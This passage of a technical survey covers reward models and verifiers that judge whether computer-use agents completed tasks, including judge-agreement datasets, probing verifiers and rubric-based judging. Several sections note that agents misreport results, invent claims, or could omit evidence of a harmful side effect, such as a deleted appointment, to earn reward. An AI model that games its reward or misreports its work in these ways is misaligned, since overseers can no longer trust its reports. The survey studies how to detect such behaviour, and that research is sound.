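The World State Model, a small model trained on only 860 trajectories from one browser, scored within about a point of GPT-4o, even on programs it had not seen in training. It was also used to select attempts for an agent to imitate, which raised the agent's success rate on tasks in the code editor VS Code from 13.0% to 23.2%. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model without this training, selected the attempts instead, the agent's success rate fell to 10.1%.

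### OS-Shepherd and agreement between judges

Most tasks have no checker to catch the stronger model's mistakes, so Qiushi Sun and colleagues compared judges with each other to build OS-Shepherd-100K, a corpus of labelled trajectories from the web, phones and three desktop operating systems. They ran agents from five model families and added several open collections. An ensemble of strong judges then evaluated each trajectory with varying numbers of screenshots, producing 321,631 verdicts.

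The researchers kept a trajectory only if the judges' verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of trajectories passed. They chose this rule over a simple majority vote because their tests had shown that judges tend to err on the same trajectories and all too readily accept incomplete tasks as complete, so a vote of three barely beat the best single judge. The corpus has 96,600 samples from about 70,000 trajectories because a trajectory can appear twice, once with a plain verdict and once with added ratings for efficiency and for staying within the task.

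Each sample also includes a written rationale, which the reward model learns to produce before its verdict. By default, the rationale comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini had not judged the trajectory or had disagreed with the final label, the team used a rationale from a judge that agreed with the label. Mixing rationales from different judges more freely had made early training unstable.

Agreement among the judges can't remove a mistake they all share, and the team does not report a human-measured error rate for the labels. They addressed the leniency in a second round of training on about 3,100 trajectories, most of which were failures that looked like successes. The model's most probable verdict on these failures was wrong, but it sometimes judged them correctly when it answered repeatedly with some randomness. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the correct verdicts.

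Tests against human labels suggest that the corpus is good enough to be useful. The nine-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd reached 86.1% accuracy on the OSReward benchmark, up from 76.7% before training. Its false positive rate fell from 40% to 14%, while recall fell from 99% to 87%. It would be hard to get this result from labels full of false successes. OS-Shepherd was still lenient on the benchmark's hardest trajectories, where it accepted 42% of the failures, down from 86% before training.

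The team does not report what the labels cost, but its prices for judging the benchmark allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 costs about 4.5 cents per verdict, so 321,631 verdicts would have cost around $14,000. Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 8.4 cents per verdict, for a total of around $27,000. People would have needed 55,000 hours to label the 70,000 trajectories at 47 minutes each. Once trained, OS-Shepherd is far cheaper to use than its teachers. A modest reinforcement-learning run with 51,200 verdicts costs about $68 with OS-Shepherd, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

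### Easy failures and near-misses

Some failures teach a reward model much more than others. Suppose an agent never leaves the home page, and the model already gives NO a probability of 0.99. The loss is 0.01 and the slope for NO is −0.01, so the example hardly changes the weights. Now suppose the agent fills in a form correctly and stops without submitting it, and the model gives NO only 0.05. The loss is 3.0 and the slope is −0.95, which is 95 times as steep. (The probabilities are invented.)

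The model also learns from the near-miss which detail matters. If every failure in the data ends on the wrong page, a model can score perfectly in training by checking only the page. Such a model would wrongly mark as a success one of GPT-5.5's attempts in the audit by Gan and colleagues, in which the agent opened the sales report for February, entered the right dates and stopped without running the report.

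Near-misses like this are a minority of the attempts an agent produces by itself. Gan and colleagues sorted 102 failures from their best GPT-5.5 setting by primary cause. In 44, the agent was scrolling up and down, repeating an action or search, or looping between pages, which is obvious from the list of actions. In about 30 others, the agent answered too early, guessed, chose a wrong value or left a form incomplete, so the attempt would look finished at first glance. A team that wants more near-misses has to look for them, as Qiushi Sun and colleagues did for their second round of training.

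Attempts that nearly succeed need especially careful labels. A wrong label produces as large a gradient as a correct one, but it pushes the model in the wrong direction. People and judges also disagree most about these attempts, so a filter that requires agreement discards many of them.

### Making failures by changing the instruction

Collections of human demonstrations contain almost no failures, because they are meant to show agents how to do a task. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create failed examples from them by keeping the recording of a success and changing the instruction so that the recording no longer fulfils it.

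For each such failure, they show GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and ask it for a different instruction that would be plausible in the same program. For example, a recording of someone saving a spreadsheet as a PDF could be paired with an instruction to save it as a CSV file. GPT-5.2 also explains the mismatch and identifies the step where it becomes clear. The team checked the results by hand and reports that every pair in an audited subset was a valid failure, but doesn't give the subset's size.

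The ExeVR-53k dataset has about 53,000 examples, each with an instruction, a video and a success label. About 23,000 of the recordings are human demonstrations from AgentNet, and 7,000 come from ScaleCUA, another open collection. In both, altering instructions brings the share of successes to 50%. The other 23,000 are attempts by 30 different agents at 361 OSWorld tasks, which the benchmark's checkers labeled. Of these attempts, 32% succeeded.

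The reward model, ExeVRM, sees the instruction and a video with one frame per step, but none of the agent's reasoning or actions. It can therefore judge a person and any kind of agent in the same way. The difficulty is the amount of image data. A vision-language model divides each frame into small patches, and dozens of sharp screenshots produce more patches than the team's hardware could handle in training. Song and colleagues remove patches in two ways:

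- Within a frame, they join neighbouring patches that look alike and drop any region of more than 40 patches, such as an empty background.
- Between frames, they drop a patch if it is almost identical to the last one they kept at the same position (a cosine similarity above 0.9999).

This let them train on frames 720 pixels high instead of 360, which raised the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. With the four-billion-parameter version, dropping repeated patches between frames gave 80.3%, compared with 77.6% for dropping uniform regions. Doing both gave 80.1%, with the highest recall and much lower memory use.

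The test set has 789 examples from four sources. Seed-2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, was the best of the prompted judges:

| Source of the recordings | ExeVRM 8B | Seed-2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL 8B (ExeVRM before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ubuntu | 82.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% | 71.4% |
| People on Ubuntu | 84.0% | 77.2% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| macOS and Windows | 89.0% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
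| Android | 83.5% | 78.0% | 74.5% | 64.5% |
| All | 84.7% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 67.7% |

ExeVRM has an overall precision of 82.9% and a recall of 87.7%, but it leads only on the last three sources. The failures there presumably come from altered instructions, as they do in its training data. On Ubuntu, where the agents themselves made the mistakes, ExeVRM is level with GPT-5.2 and slightly behind Seed-2.0 Pro. That part of the test covers only ten tasks, so the small gap to Seed-2.0 Pro means little. Still, the test shows no advantage for ExeVRM on the kind of failures an agent produces while it is being trained.

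One possible reason is that a recording with an altered instruction shows someone competently finishing a different task, so it contains no wandering, unsubmitted forms or mistaken announcements of success. The model may learn to notice that the instruction and the video don't match, which is only part of judging completion. The other possible reason is that the model learned to recognise GPT-5.2's writing. If the original instructions kept their wording, then in the demonstration data the instructions from GPT-5.2 always belong to failures, and a model could exploit this without watching the video. Song and colleagues don't report a test for this. A simple test would be to hide the video and see whether a model can still predict the label.

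### What a good dataset varies

The training sets differ widely in how they combine tasks, agents and labels. OSReward, the last row in the table, is for testing only.

| Dataset | Size | Source of trajectories | Source of labels | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL's reward-model data | 12,200 | Scripts and several agents on the WebArena sites | Checkers | Not reported |
| World State Model data | 860, plus 1,000 screenshot pairs | Two agents on 43 Chrome tasks | GPT-4o, where the checker agreed | Not reported |
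| ExeVR-53k | About 53,000 | Demonstrations and 30 agents | Checkers, existing demonstrations and altered instructions | 50% for demonstrations, 32% for OSWorld agents |
| OS-Shepherd-100K | 96,600 from 70,000 trajectories | Agents from five families and open collections | Agreement between judges | 59% |
| OSReward | 1,019 | Agents from four families | People | 43% |

Training on varied tasks and sites should stop a reward model from memorising what success looks like on a few pages. Using agents of different strengths can supply near-misses. OS-Shepherd takes its phone data from a collection in which a strong and a weak agent attempted the same tasks, which produced about 1,000 failures that looked like successes. Having several attempts at each task, with different outcomes, also helps because the model then can't infer the label from the instruction alone.

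The balance of successes and failures affects how strict the model is. Suppose that 32% of attempts succeed, as in the OSWorld part of ExeVR-53k, and a developer resamples them to reach 50%. For any group of attempts that the model can't tell apart, this multiplies the odds of success by

$$\frac{0.50/0.32}{0.50/0.68} = \frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 2.1.$$

A group in which 35% of attempts succeed has odds of 0.54. Resampling raises the odds to 1.14, so the model gives YES a probability of 0.53 and accepts the whole group, although most of the attempts failed. In general, a model trained on balanced data accepts any group that succeeds more often than the original average. Balancing prevents the model from answering NO to everything, but it also raises the false positive rate unless the developer raises the threshold.

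Researchers have tested few of these choices directly. When Zeyi Sun and colleagues left the 1,000 screenshot pairs out of their training data, precision fell by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Qiushi Sun and colleagues compared training stages and model sizes, and found that a 35-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd was no more accurate on the full benchmark than the smaller one. Song and colleagues compared resolutions, ways of removing patches and model sizes. None of the three teams reports changing the number of tasks, sites or agents while keeping the amount of data fixed, or comparing a model trained on real failures with one trained on synthetic failures.

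The World State Model's results on unfamiliar programs suggest that variety in software may matter less than expected, but they come from a single small dataset. The OSWorld part of ExeVR-53k would allow a better test because it has about 64 attempts per task. Someone could train one model on 60 attempts at each of 60 tasks and another on 10 attempts at each of 360 tasks, for 3,600 examples each, and compare them on software that appears in neither training set.

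## What must the reward model see, and by what criteria should it judge?

The reward model's instructions in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) include an example task in which an agent must open report.docx in a word processor, change the title to "2026 Q1 Sales Review" and save the file. If the agent types the new title and stops, the last screenshot shows the right document with the right title, but the file on disk still has the old one. A careful judge might notice a marker for unsaved changes. If the program shows no such marker, nobody can tell from the screenshot whether the agent succeeded.

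*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of mistake. An agent was asked to set the line length in the code editor VS Code to 50, but it set a related option to 50 instead. The reward models compared in the paper checked for the value and approved the attempt, although the trajectory showed that the agent had changed the wrong option. More evidence would help with the unsaved file, but here the reward models needed better criteria for what to check.

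### What a recorded trajectory shows

WebRL's reward model receives the last page and the list of actions, while ExeVRM receives a video with one frame per step. The two models differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which input is better. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares inputs more cleanly by giving different ones to the same prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge assessed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself and by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, at 361 desktop tasks from a revised edition of OSWorld. People determined which attempts had actually succeeded.

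| What the judge receives | Precision, Claude's attempts | Recall, Claude's attempts | Accuracy, Claude's attempts | Accuracy, UI-TARS's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 85.7% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last screenshot and last two actions | 87.7% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Last screenshot and all actions | 91.6% | 77.2% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 87.1% | 88.2% | 83.7% | 86.7% |
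| Last 15 screenshots, all actions and the agent's text | 87.7% | 89.5% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

Some of these inputs come from earlier projects, including WebRL, but the comparison does not include WebRL's trained model.

Reward models perform worst when they see only the last screenshot. *SmartSnap* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, explains that an agent may fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page before stopping. Adding the list of actions helps, but the list records only what the agent tried, not whether it worked. A click meant for "Save" may have missed the button or opened a dialog that the agent never confirmed.

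Earlier screenshots mainly help the judge recognise successes. The last 15 screenshots raised recall by 11 points and lowered precision by 4.5, compared with the last screenshot and all actions. If about two thirds of Claude's attempts succeeded, as the published figures imply, the false positive rate rose from roughly 14% to 25%. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a screenshot-only judge ten screenshots instead of two. Averaged over eight models, recall rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, while precision stayed at 84.9%. A judge tends to reject an attempt when it can't find proof of success. Earlier screenshots often contain that proof, but they are less useful for detecting an attempt that only looks finished.

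Longer inputs also take more compute and can make it harder for the reward model to pick out the one screenshot that matters. In one set-up that Xiong and colleagues measured, reading ten screenshots once takes about 16,600 tokens per trajectory, and some trajectories run to dozens of steps.

### The agent's own account

Agents also write about what they are doing, and many end with an answer or a report. When the task is a question, the answer is part of the outcome, so the judge has to read it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that found the neighbourhood maps a user wanted but never returned the list. A judge that looked only at the pages could easily have passed this agent.

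An agent's answer is poor evidence of its own correctness, though. Another agent in the same paper read a research abstract reporting a 2.8% improvement and told the user it was 6.2%. *SmartSnap* adds that an agent in training has an incentive to leave its failures out of its report, because the report affects its reward.

Cui and colleagues found that adding the actions and the agent's text to the 15 screenshots raised accuracy by 1.0 point on Claude's attempts and lowered it by 1.4 points on UI-TARS's. They attribute the drop to false statements in the reasoning of UI-TARS, the weaker agent. The differences amount to only four or five trajectories, but the direction was the same on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

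They got a larger effect by editing the text. Their own verifier first has a language model summarise what the agent observed and did at each step, leaving out the agent's plans and interpretations. Without the summaries, accuracy measured against the benchmark's checkers fell from 85.0% to 82.8% on UI-TARS's attempts and by 0.3 points on Claude's.

### Inspecting the environment after the agent stops

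Some outcomes don't appear in the recording. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, give the example of a phone agent that has to take two photos. Even a human reviewer couldn't tell from the screenshots of the camera app whether the agent succeeded, but the phone is still running, so anyone can open the gallery and check.

ProRe automates this. GPT-4o reads the instruction, works out what should be true if the attempt succeeded, and writes a probing task, such as finding the newly taken photos. A second GUI agent carries out the probing task on the phone and also summarises the original attempt and its own findings as short claims. GPT-4o compares the two sets of claims and gives a verdict. On more than 3,000 trajectories from three phone benchmarks, ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy. In smaller trials, it improved accuracy by 4.0 points on desktop tasks and 6.5 points on web tasks.

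This approach assumes that checking a result is easier than producing it. Dai and colleagues tested this assumption by giving the same agent both the original tasks and probing tasks that check their results. The agent did better on the probing tasks but still failed about a third of them. It completed 66.7% of the probing tasks and 53.6% of the original ones on AndroidWorld, and 65.9% and 27.5% on AndroidLab. Probing also took about half as many steps.

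Cui and colleagues offer weaker evidence for the same assumption. They compare their verifier's accuracy of 83.1% with the agent's success rate of 55.9%. But a verifier that always answered "success" would be right 55.9% of the time.

Their verifier, VAGEN, probes only when it has to. It starts with the last screenshot and the summary of the agent's actions, and stops if they settle the matter. Otherwise it retrieves earlier screenshots that look relevant. If those don't suffice either, it runs commands, executes Python code or operates the interface itself. On the same trajectories as in the table above, with people supplying the labels:

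| Verifier | Accuracy, Claude's attempts | Accuracy, UI-TARS's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

VAGEN's precision and recall on Claude's attempts were 94.0% and 95.2%, which implies a false positive rate of about 12%, half that of the judge with 15 screenshots. When Cui and colleagues removed the tools for inspecting the environment, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on Claude's attempts and 5.8 points on UI-TARS's, again measured against the checkers. Operating the interface mattered more than running shell commands and Python. VAGEN also used fewer images than ProRe, about 12 per trajectory instead of 24, because the recording often contained the information it needed.

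Training on VAGEN's better verdicts also produced a better agent. After reinforcement learning on 6,000 generated tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on the benchmark rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with rewards from VAGEN, and to 30.5% with rewards from ProRe.

### How VeriCUA learns what to check

ProRe and VAGEN both rely on general models to choose the checks. Wang and colleagues argue that this is their weak point, because no one can know what a check will reveal before running it. For a task that required adding speaking notes to every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 selected a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. Finding one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the task was incomplete.

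VeriCUA consists of a judge, which its developers train, and a probe, which they leave unchanged. The judge is a small vision-language model, and the probe is an existing GUI agent. A verification proceeds as follows:

1. The judge receives the instruction, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure. In either case the verification ends.
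3. Otherwise the judge sends the unresolved checks to the probe. The probe takes up to 15 steps in the live environment, under instructions to inspect it without changing anything.
4. The probe returns screenshots and an updated status for each check it could settle. The judge keeps the wording of the checks and decides again. It can call the probe at most twice.

In one case the agent had to disable the Presenter Console, a feature of the presentation program, but the recorded screenshots never showed the setting. An untrained judge prompted the probe to confirm that the console was disabled, and the probe hadn't found the setting after nine steps. VeriCUA's check also included the setting's location, under Tools and then Options, and the probe found it in two steps.

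The judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 verifications by another model, Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts matched the benchmark's checkers. Reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks followed, with these rewards:

| Judge's final verdict | Probe not used | Probe used |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when a probe is worthwhile. Suppose the judge would be right with probability $p$ if it answered now and with probability $q$ after probing, and ignore the risk of ending without a verdict. The expected rewards are

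$$p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3,$$

so probing pays if

$$p < \frac{q + 0.4}{1.7}.$$

If a probe would make the judge 90% certain, the judge should probe whenever it is currently less than 76% certain. Because the schedule penalizes a wrong verdict less after probing, even a probe that adds no information ($q = p$) is worthwhile when the judge is less than 57% certain. The penalty for running out of probes without a verdict reduces this incentive.

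The training also has to cope with having only one try per case. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts from the same starting point, but a verifier starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and the probe's own clicks can alter it. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each verification with the others in its batch, which come from different tasks. The training signal is the verification's own reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation, so the judge learns to repeat verifications that earned more than the average.

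They tested the result on 414 trajectories from OSWorld, 100 from the phone benchmark MobileWorld and 100 from the hard part of WebArena-Verified. The figures show how often each judge agreed with the checkers:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, 4 billion parameters | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| The same model before training | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
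| VeriCUA, 1 billion parameters | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |
| GPT-5.4 with the same probe | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy for checking matters more than model size. The average scores support this better than the results on individual benchmarks do. On OSWorld, the only benchmark VeriCUA trained on, GPT-5.4 matched VeriCUA without any such training and scored 8 points higher than the untrained small model. GPT-5.4's low average comes mostly from the phone tasks. On the web tasks, training improved the small model by 1.25 points, which is far too small a gain to be meaningful with 100 trajectories. Always answering "success" or always answering "failure", whichever is right more often, would score at least 50% there. The evidence that VeriCUA's strategy carries over to websites is therefore weak.

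The evidence for probing is stronger. Without access to the probe, the trained judge's agreement on OSWorld was 74.09%, nearly 8 points lower than with it. VeriCUA used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 prompted with two worked examples. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter probe with a 4-billion-parameter one made no measurable difference.

These tests include only trajectories that ended the same way in six replays, so they leave out the unstable cases where a verifier might be least accurate. When VeriCUA supplied the rewards for training an agent, it agreed with the checkers 81.4% of the time. It called the probe in only 4.3% of its decisions, so it based nearly all of those rewards on recorded evidence alone. The trained agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 123 before training and 128 after training with rewards from the untrained version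 of VeriCUA.

### Letting the agent collect the proof

A separate verifier needs the agent's environment to stay open after the attempt, which ties up a virtual machine or phone emulator. *SmartSnap* avoids this by having the agent prove that it succeeded before it stops. After installing a browser extension, for example, the agent may look for the new icon in the toolbar, because a closed confirmation window doesn't prove that the installation worked.

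The agent doesn't describe its evidence in words. It submits the numbers of the steps that it considers decisive, and the software retrieves the recorded action and result for each. The judge sees only these pairs, the instruction and the agent's final message, and must assume that anything not shown did not happen. The agent's reward is the sum of four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{complete}} + R_{\text{concise}}.$$

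$R_{\text{complete}}$ is 1 if the evidence proves success and 0 otherwise. The agent also gets a small reward for relevant evidence, even if that evidence proves failure, and a small penalty for badly formatted or lengthy submissions.

On AndroidLab, *SmartSnap* reports gains of up to 26.08% for models with 8 billion parameters and up to 16.66% for models with 30 billion. The baseline is the same model without training, so these gains don't isolate the benefit of collecting evidence from what the agent learned about using a phone.

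An agent that selects the evidence can leave out a screenshot, though it cannot invent one. It might submit screenshots showing that it added the right appointment and omit the one showing that it deleted another. The judge would see no sign of the deletion, so reinforcement learning would reward this behavior.

Other projects check the environment's state through software rather than only through the screen. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) proposes the conditions for success, then checks them with system and application tools as well as the interface. *OpenComputer* (2026) has a coding agent write an inspection module for each application, which reports the application's internal state in a structured form. The coding agent tests each module against the running program and repairs it until it works reliably. The module resembles a checker, but it is written per application rather than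 per task, so it can serve many instructions. This approach requires software that a program can query, which excludes most websites that the researchers don't host themselves.

### Rubrics in the Universal Verifier

A verifier with all the evidence can still judge by the wrong criteria. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier around rubrics, written lists of conditions for success. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of its improvement during development.

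Early rubrics often demanded things the user never requested. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, one rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With those three requirements removed, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

Another problem was that overlapping items penalized the same mistake twice. One task was to find which member of either of two boy bands has the longest last name and report his net worth. The agent chose Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is longer. It should lose points for that choice, but not again on the next item, which only tests whether it correctly looked up the net worth of the person it chose.

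The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the instruction alone, before it sees the trajectory. When one model call wrote the rubric and also saw the trajectory, the model tended to write conditions the agent had already met. Some rubric items are conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a particular flight, the item about the price is dropped when no such flight exists.

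Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each rubric item and examines the few most relevant to each, so it can use the whole trajectory without reading everything at once. It scores the rubric first from the agent's text and then again with the screenshots, because the agent may have invented a claim that appears in its text but not on any screen. A separate step checks for side effects, such as an unrequested product in the shopping cart. The whole process is compute-intensive, taking 65 model calls for a trajectory with 47 screenshots and three rubric items.

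The verifier returns two scores. The outcome score is 1 or 0 and depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the items that apply}}{\text{points available on those items}}.$$

Unlike the scores of a process reward model, it covers the whole attempt.

The two scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. If a product is sold out and the agent reports this clearly, it can get full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no product. Login walls, closed businesses and CAPTCHAs also count as uncontrollable. The agent loses process points for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one try. This distinction matters in training because an outcome reward gives a competent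 attempt at an impossible task the same 0 as a careless attempt.

### How much the rubrics reduce false positives

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the judges from two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the final answer. The other, called WebJudge, reads the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots. The researchers labelled 140 trajectories themselves, and annotators at Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives each judge's false positive and false negative rates:

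| Judge and model | False positives, own set | False negatives, own set | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's main comparison is between the Universal Verifier, which has a false positive rate near zero, and judges using older models, which have rates of at least 45% and 22%. Giving WebVoyager's judge the same model as the Universal Verifier cut its false positive rate on the first set from 45% to 10%. The rubric design still has an advantage, though a smaller one, because the older judges also rejected many more successes when they became stricter.

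Two features of the tests favour the Universal Verifier. Its designer revised it over 32 rounds, measuring progress on the 140 trajectories, so the 1% partly reflects tuning. The table also uses the Browserbase labels that annotators gave after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments then, 33 of them towards the verifier's.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator approved an attempt to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, but changed the label after the verifier identified a cheaper one in the search results. But annotators may also defer to a detailed explanation. Against their original labels, the Universal Verifier still had a false positive rate of only 5%, but it rejected 62% of the attempts they had labeled successful.

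The choice of labels also affects the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 matches the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57, but only with the revised labels. With the original ones it is 0.39, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57. The low false positive rate is therefore well supported, and the claim of human-level agreement is not.

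Much of the remaining disagreement is about strictness. During development, the verifier failed one attempt because the agent claimed without proof that most courses on a website can be audited for free. The designer then added a general rule separating minor faults from critical ones, and rules of this kind produced some of the largest improvements. Human judges also differ in strictness. An expert on the team rechecked 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successes and failed 8 of them by the team's stricter standard.

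### Eight categories and two extra checks

AdaptRubric, the method of Xiong and colleagues, is a much cheaper way to supply criteria. It has a fixed rubric for each of eight categories of task:

- finding information
- creating or changing something
- deleting
- communicating
- moving or copying
- changing a setting or navigating
- combining several goals
- anything else

To write the rubrics, the researchers collected 232 phone-task attempts whose outcomes were known. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised what distinguished the successes from the failures and revised the rubrics where they led to wrong verdicts.

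For a new task, one model call picks the category and a second adds zero to two checks specific to the instruction. Each check must be based on an explicit phrase or value in the instruction, which guards against the invented requirements that Rosset and colleagues had trouble with. A third call then judges up to ten screenshots by the combined criteria.

In one example, the agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note but typed it below the existing text. The judge wrongly marked this as a success when it had only the category rubric or only the extra check. With both, it detected the order of the lines. On a larger scale, removing either part lowered the accuracy of one judge model by about 2 points, and removing both lowered it by 5.4.

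Xiong and colleagues tested the method with eight judge models on OGRBench, a set of 1,409 trajectories from five platforms. They compared it with the judges from ZeroGUI and OS-Themis. ZeroGUI's judge takes a majority vote of four readings of the screenshots, while OS-Themis splits the task into milestones and has several agents verify them. All three methods received at most ten screenshots.

| Judge model | ZeroGUI | OS-Themis | AdaptRubric |
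|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.3% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.1% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.7% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Average | 85.0% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

AdaptRubric beat ZeroGUI with every model, but often by less than the sampling error, which is about 0.9 points for each figure. Its average advantage comes almost entirely from phone tasks (5.5 points) and web tasks (4.9 points). On the three desktop systems, it was at most 0.4 points ahead. The phone result needs more caution than the web result because half of the attempts used to write the rubrics came from AndroidWorld, which also supplies OGRBench's phone tasks.

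With some models, simpler judges did about as well as AdaptRubric. DigiRL's judge makes a single call with one generic prompt. On Qwen3-VL-235B, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.7, compared with 86.8 for AdaptRubric. On Qwen3-VL-32B, DistRL's similar judge scored slightly higher than AdaptRubric, 85.8 to 85.1. Detailed criteria helped more with the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, where AdaptRubric scored 84.3 and DigiRL's judge scored 80.0.

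AdaptRubric uses few additional tokens. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge model, it used 19,100 tokens per trajectory, compared with 16,600 for DigiRL's judge, 71,100 for ZeroGUI's and 173,000 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was the most accurate method with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, but with Qwen3-VL-8B it was 5 points less accurate than AdaptRubric despite using nine times as many tokens.

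## How does an agent learn from the verdicts?

An outcome reward model gives one verdict per attempt, but an attempt can contain ten or twenty actions. The learning algorithm has to convert that verdict into a change in the probability of each action. This is hardest for failed attempts, because most of them contain some good actions. Suppose an agent has to list a customer's cancelled orders. It opens the sales menu, opens the orders page, filters the orders by status and stops without filtering them by customer. The verdict is 0, although the first three actions were right.

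### Imitating the successes

Filtered behaviour cloning ignores this attempt altogether. Its loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat{R}(I,\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, I)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, such as the current page and its own earlier actions. A verdict of 1 raises the probability of every action in the attempt. A verdict of 0 multiplies the whole sum by zero, so the attempt has no effect. *WebGym* arrives at the same update from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that weights each action by the reward of the attempt.

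The method needs no critic, but the agent learns nothing from failures and copies every action in a success. If it scrolled down six times before it found the right link, it learns to scroll. Qi and colleagues report that agents trained this way tend to repeat actions too often, as agents trained on demonstrations do. A false positive makes the agent copy a whole failed attempt.

In WebRL's experiments, filtered behaviour cloning raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 20.6% to 23.0%, a gain of four tasks out of 165. But that agent learned from a single batch of attempts. *WebGym* repeated the cycle of attempting, filtering and imitating, and its agent's success rate on a different benchmark rose by nearly 17 percentage points. Its training runs began at different levels and converged after about 24,000 trajectories. WebRL's small gain may therefore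 be due as much to the single batch as to the loss function.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

More selective methods estimate an advantage for each action, which is the expected reward after taking the action minus the expected reward before it. A critic supplies these estimates. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) then imitates every action in the data with a weight of

$$\exp\big(A(s_t, a_t, I) / \beta\big),$$

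where a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more unequal. With $\beta = 0.5$, an action with an advantage of +0.4 gets a weight of 2.23, and one with an advantage of −0.1 gets 0.82.

Both weights are positive, so AWR still trains the agent to imitate the worse action, only less strongly. Qi and colleagues object that a developer must then either leave out failed attempts, which wastes information, or include them, which may make wrong actions more probable.

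Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, replaced the weights with a cut-off. Their agent imitates an action only if its estimated advantage exceeds $1/H$, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. For any step before the last, the estimate is

$$A_t = \lambda^{H-t} r + \big(1 - \lambda^{H-t} r\big)\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big),$$

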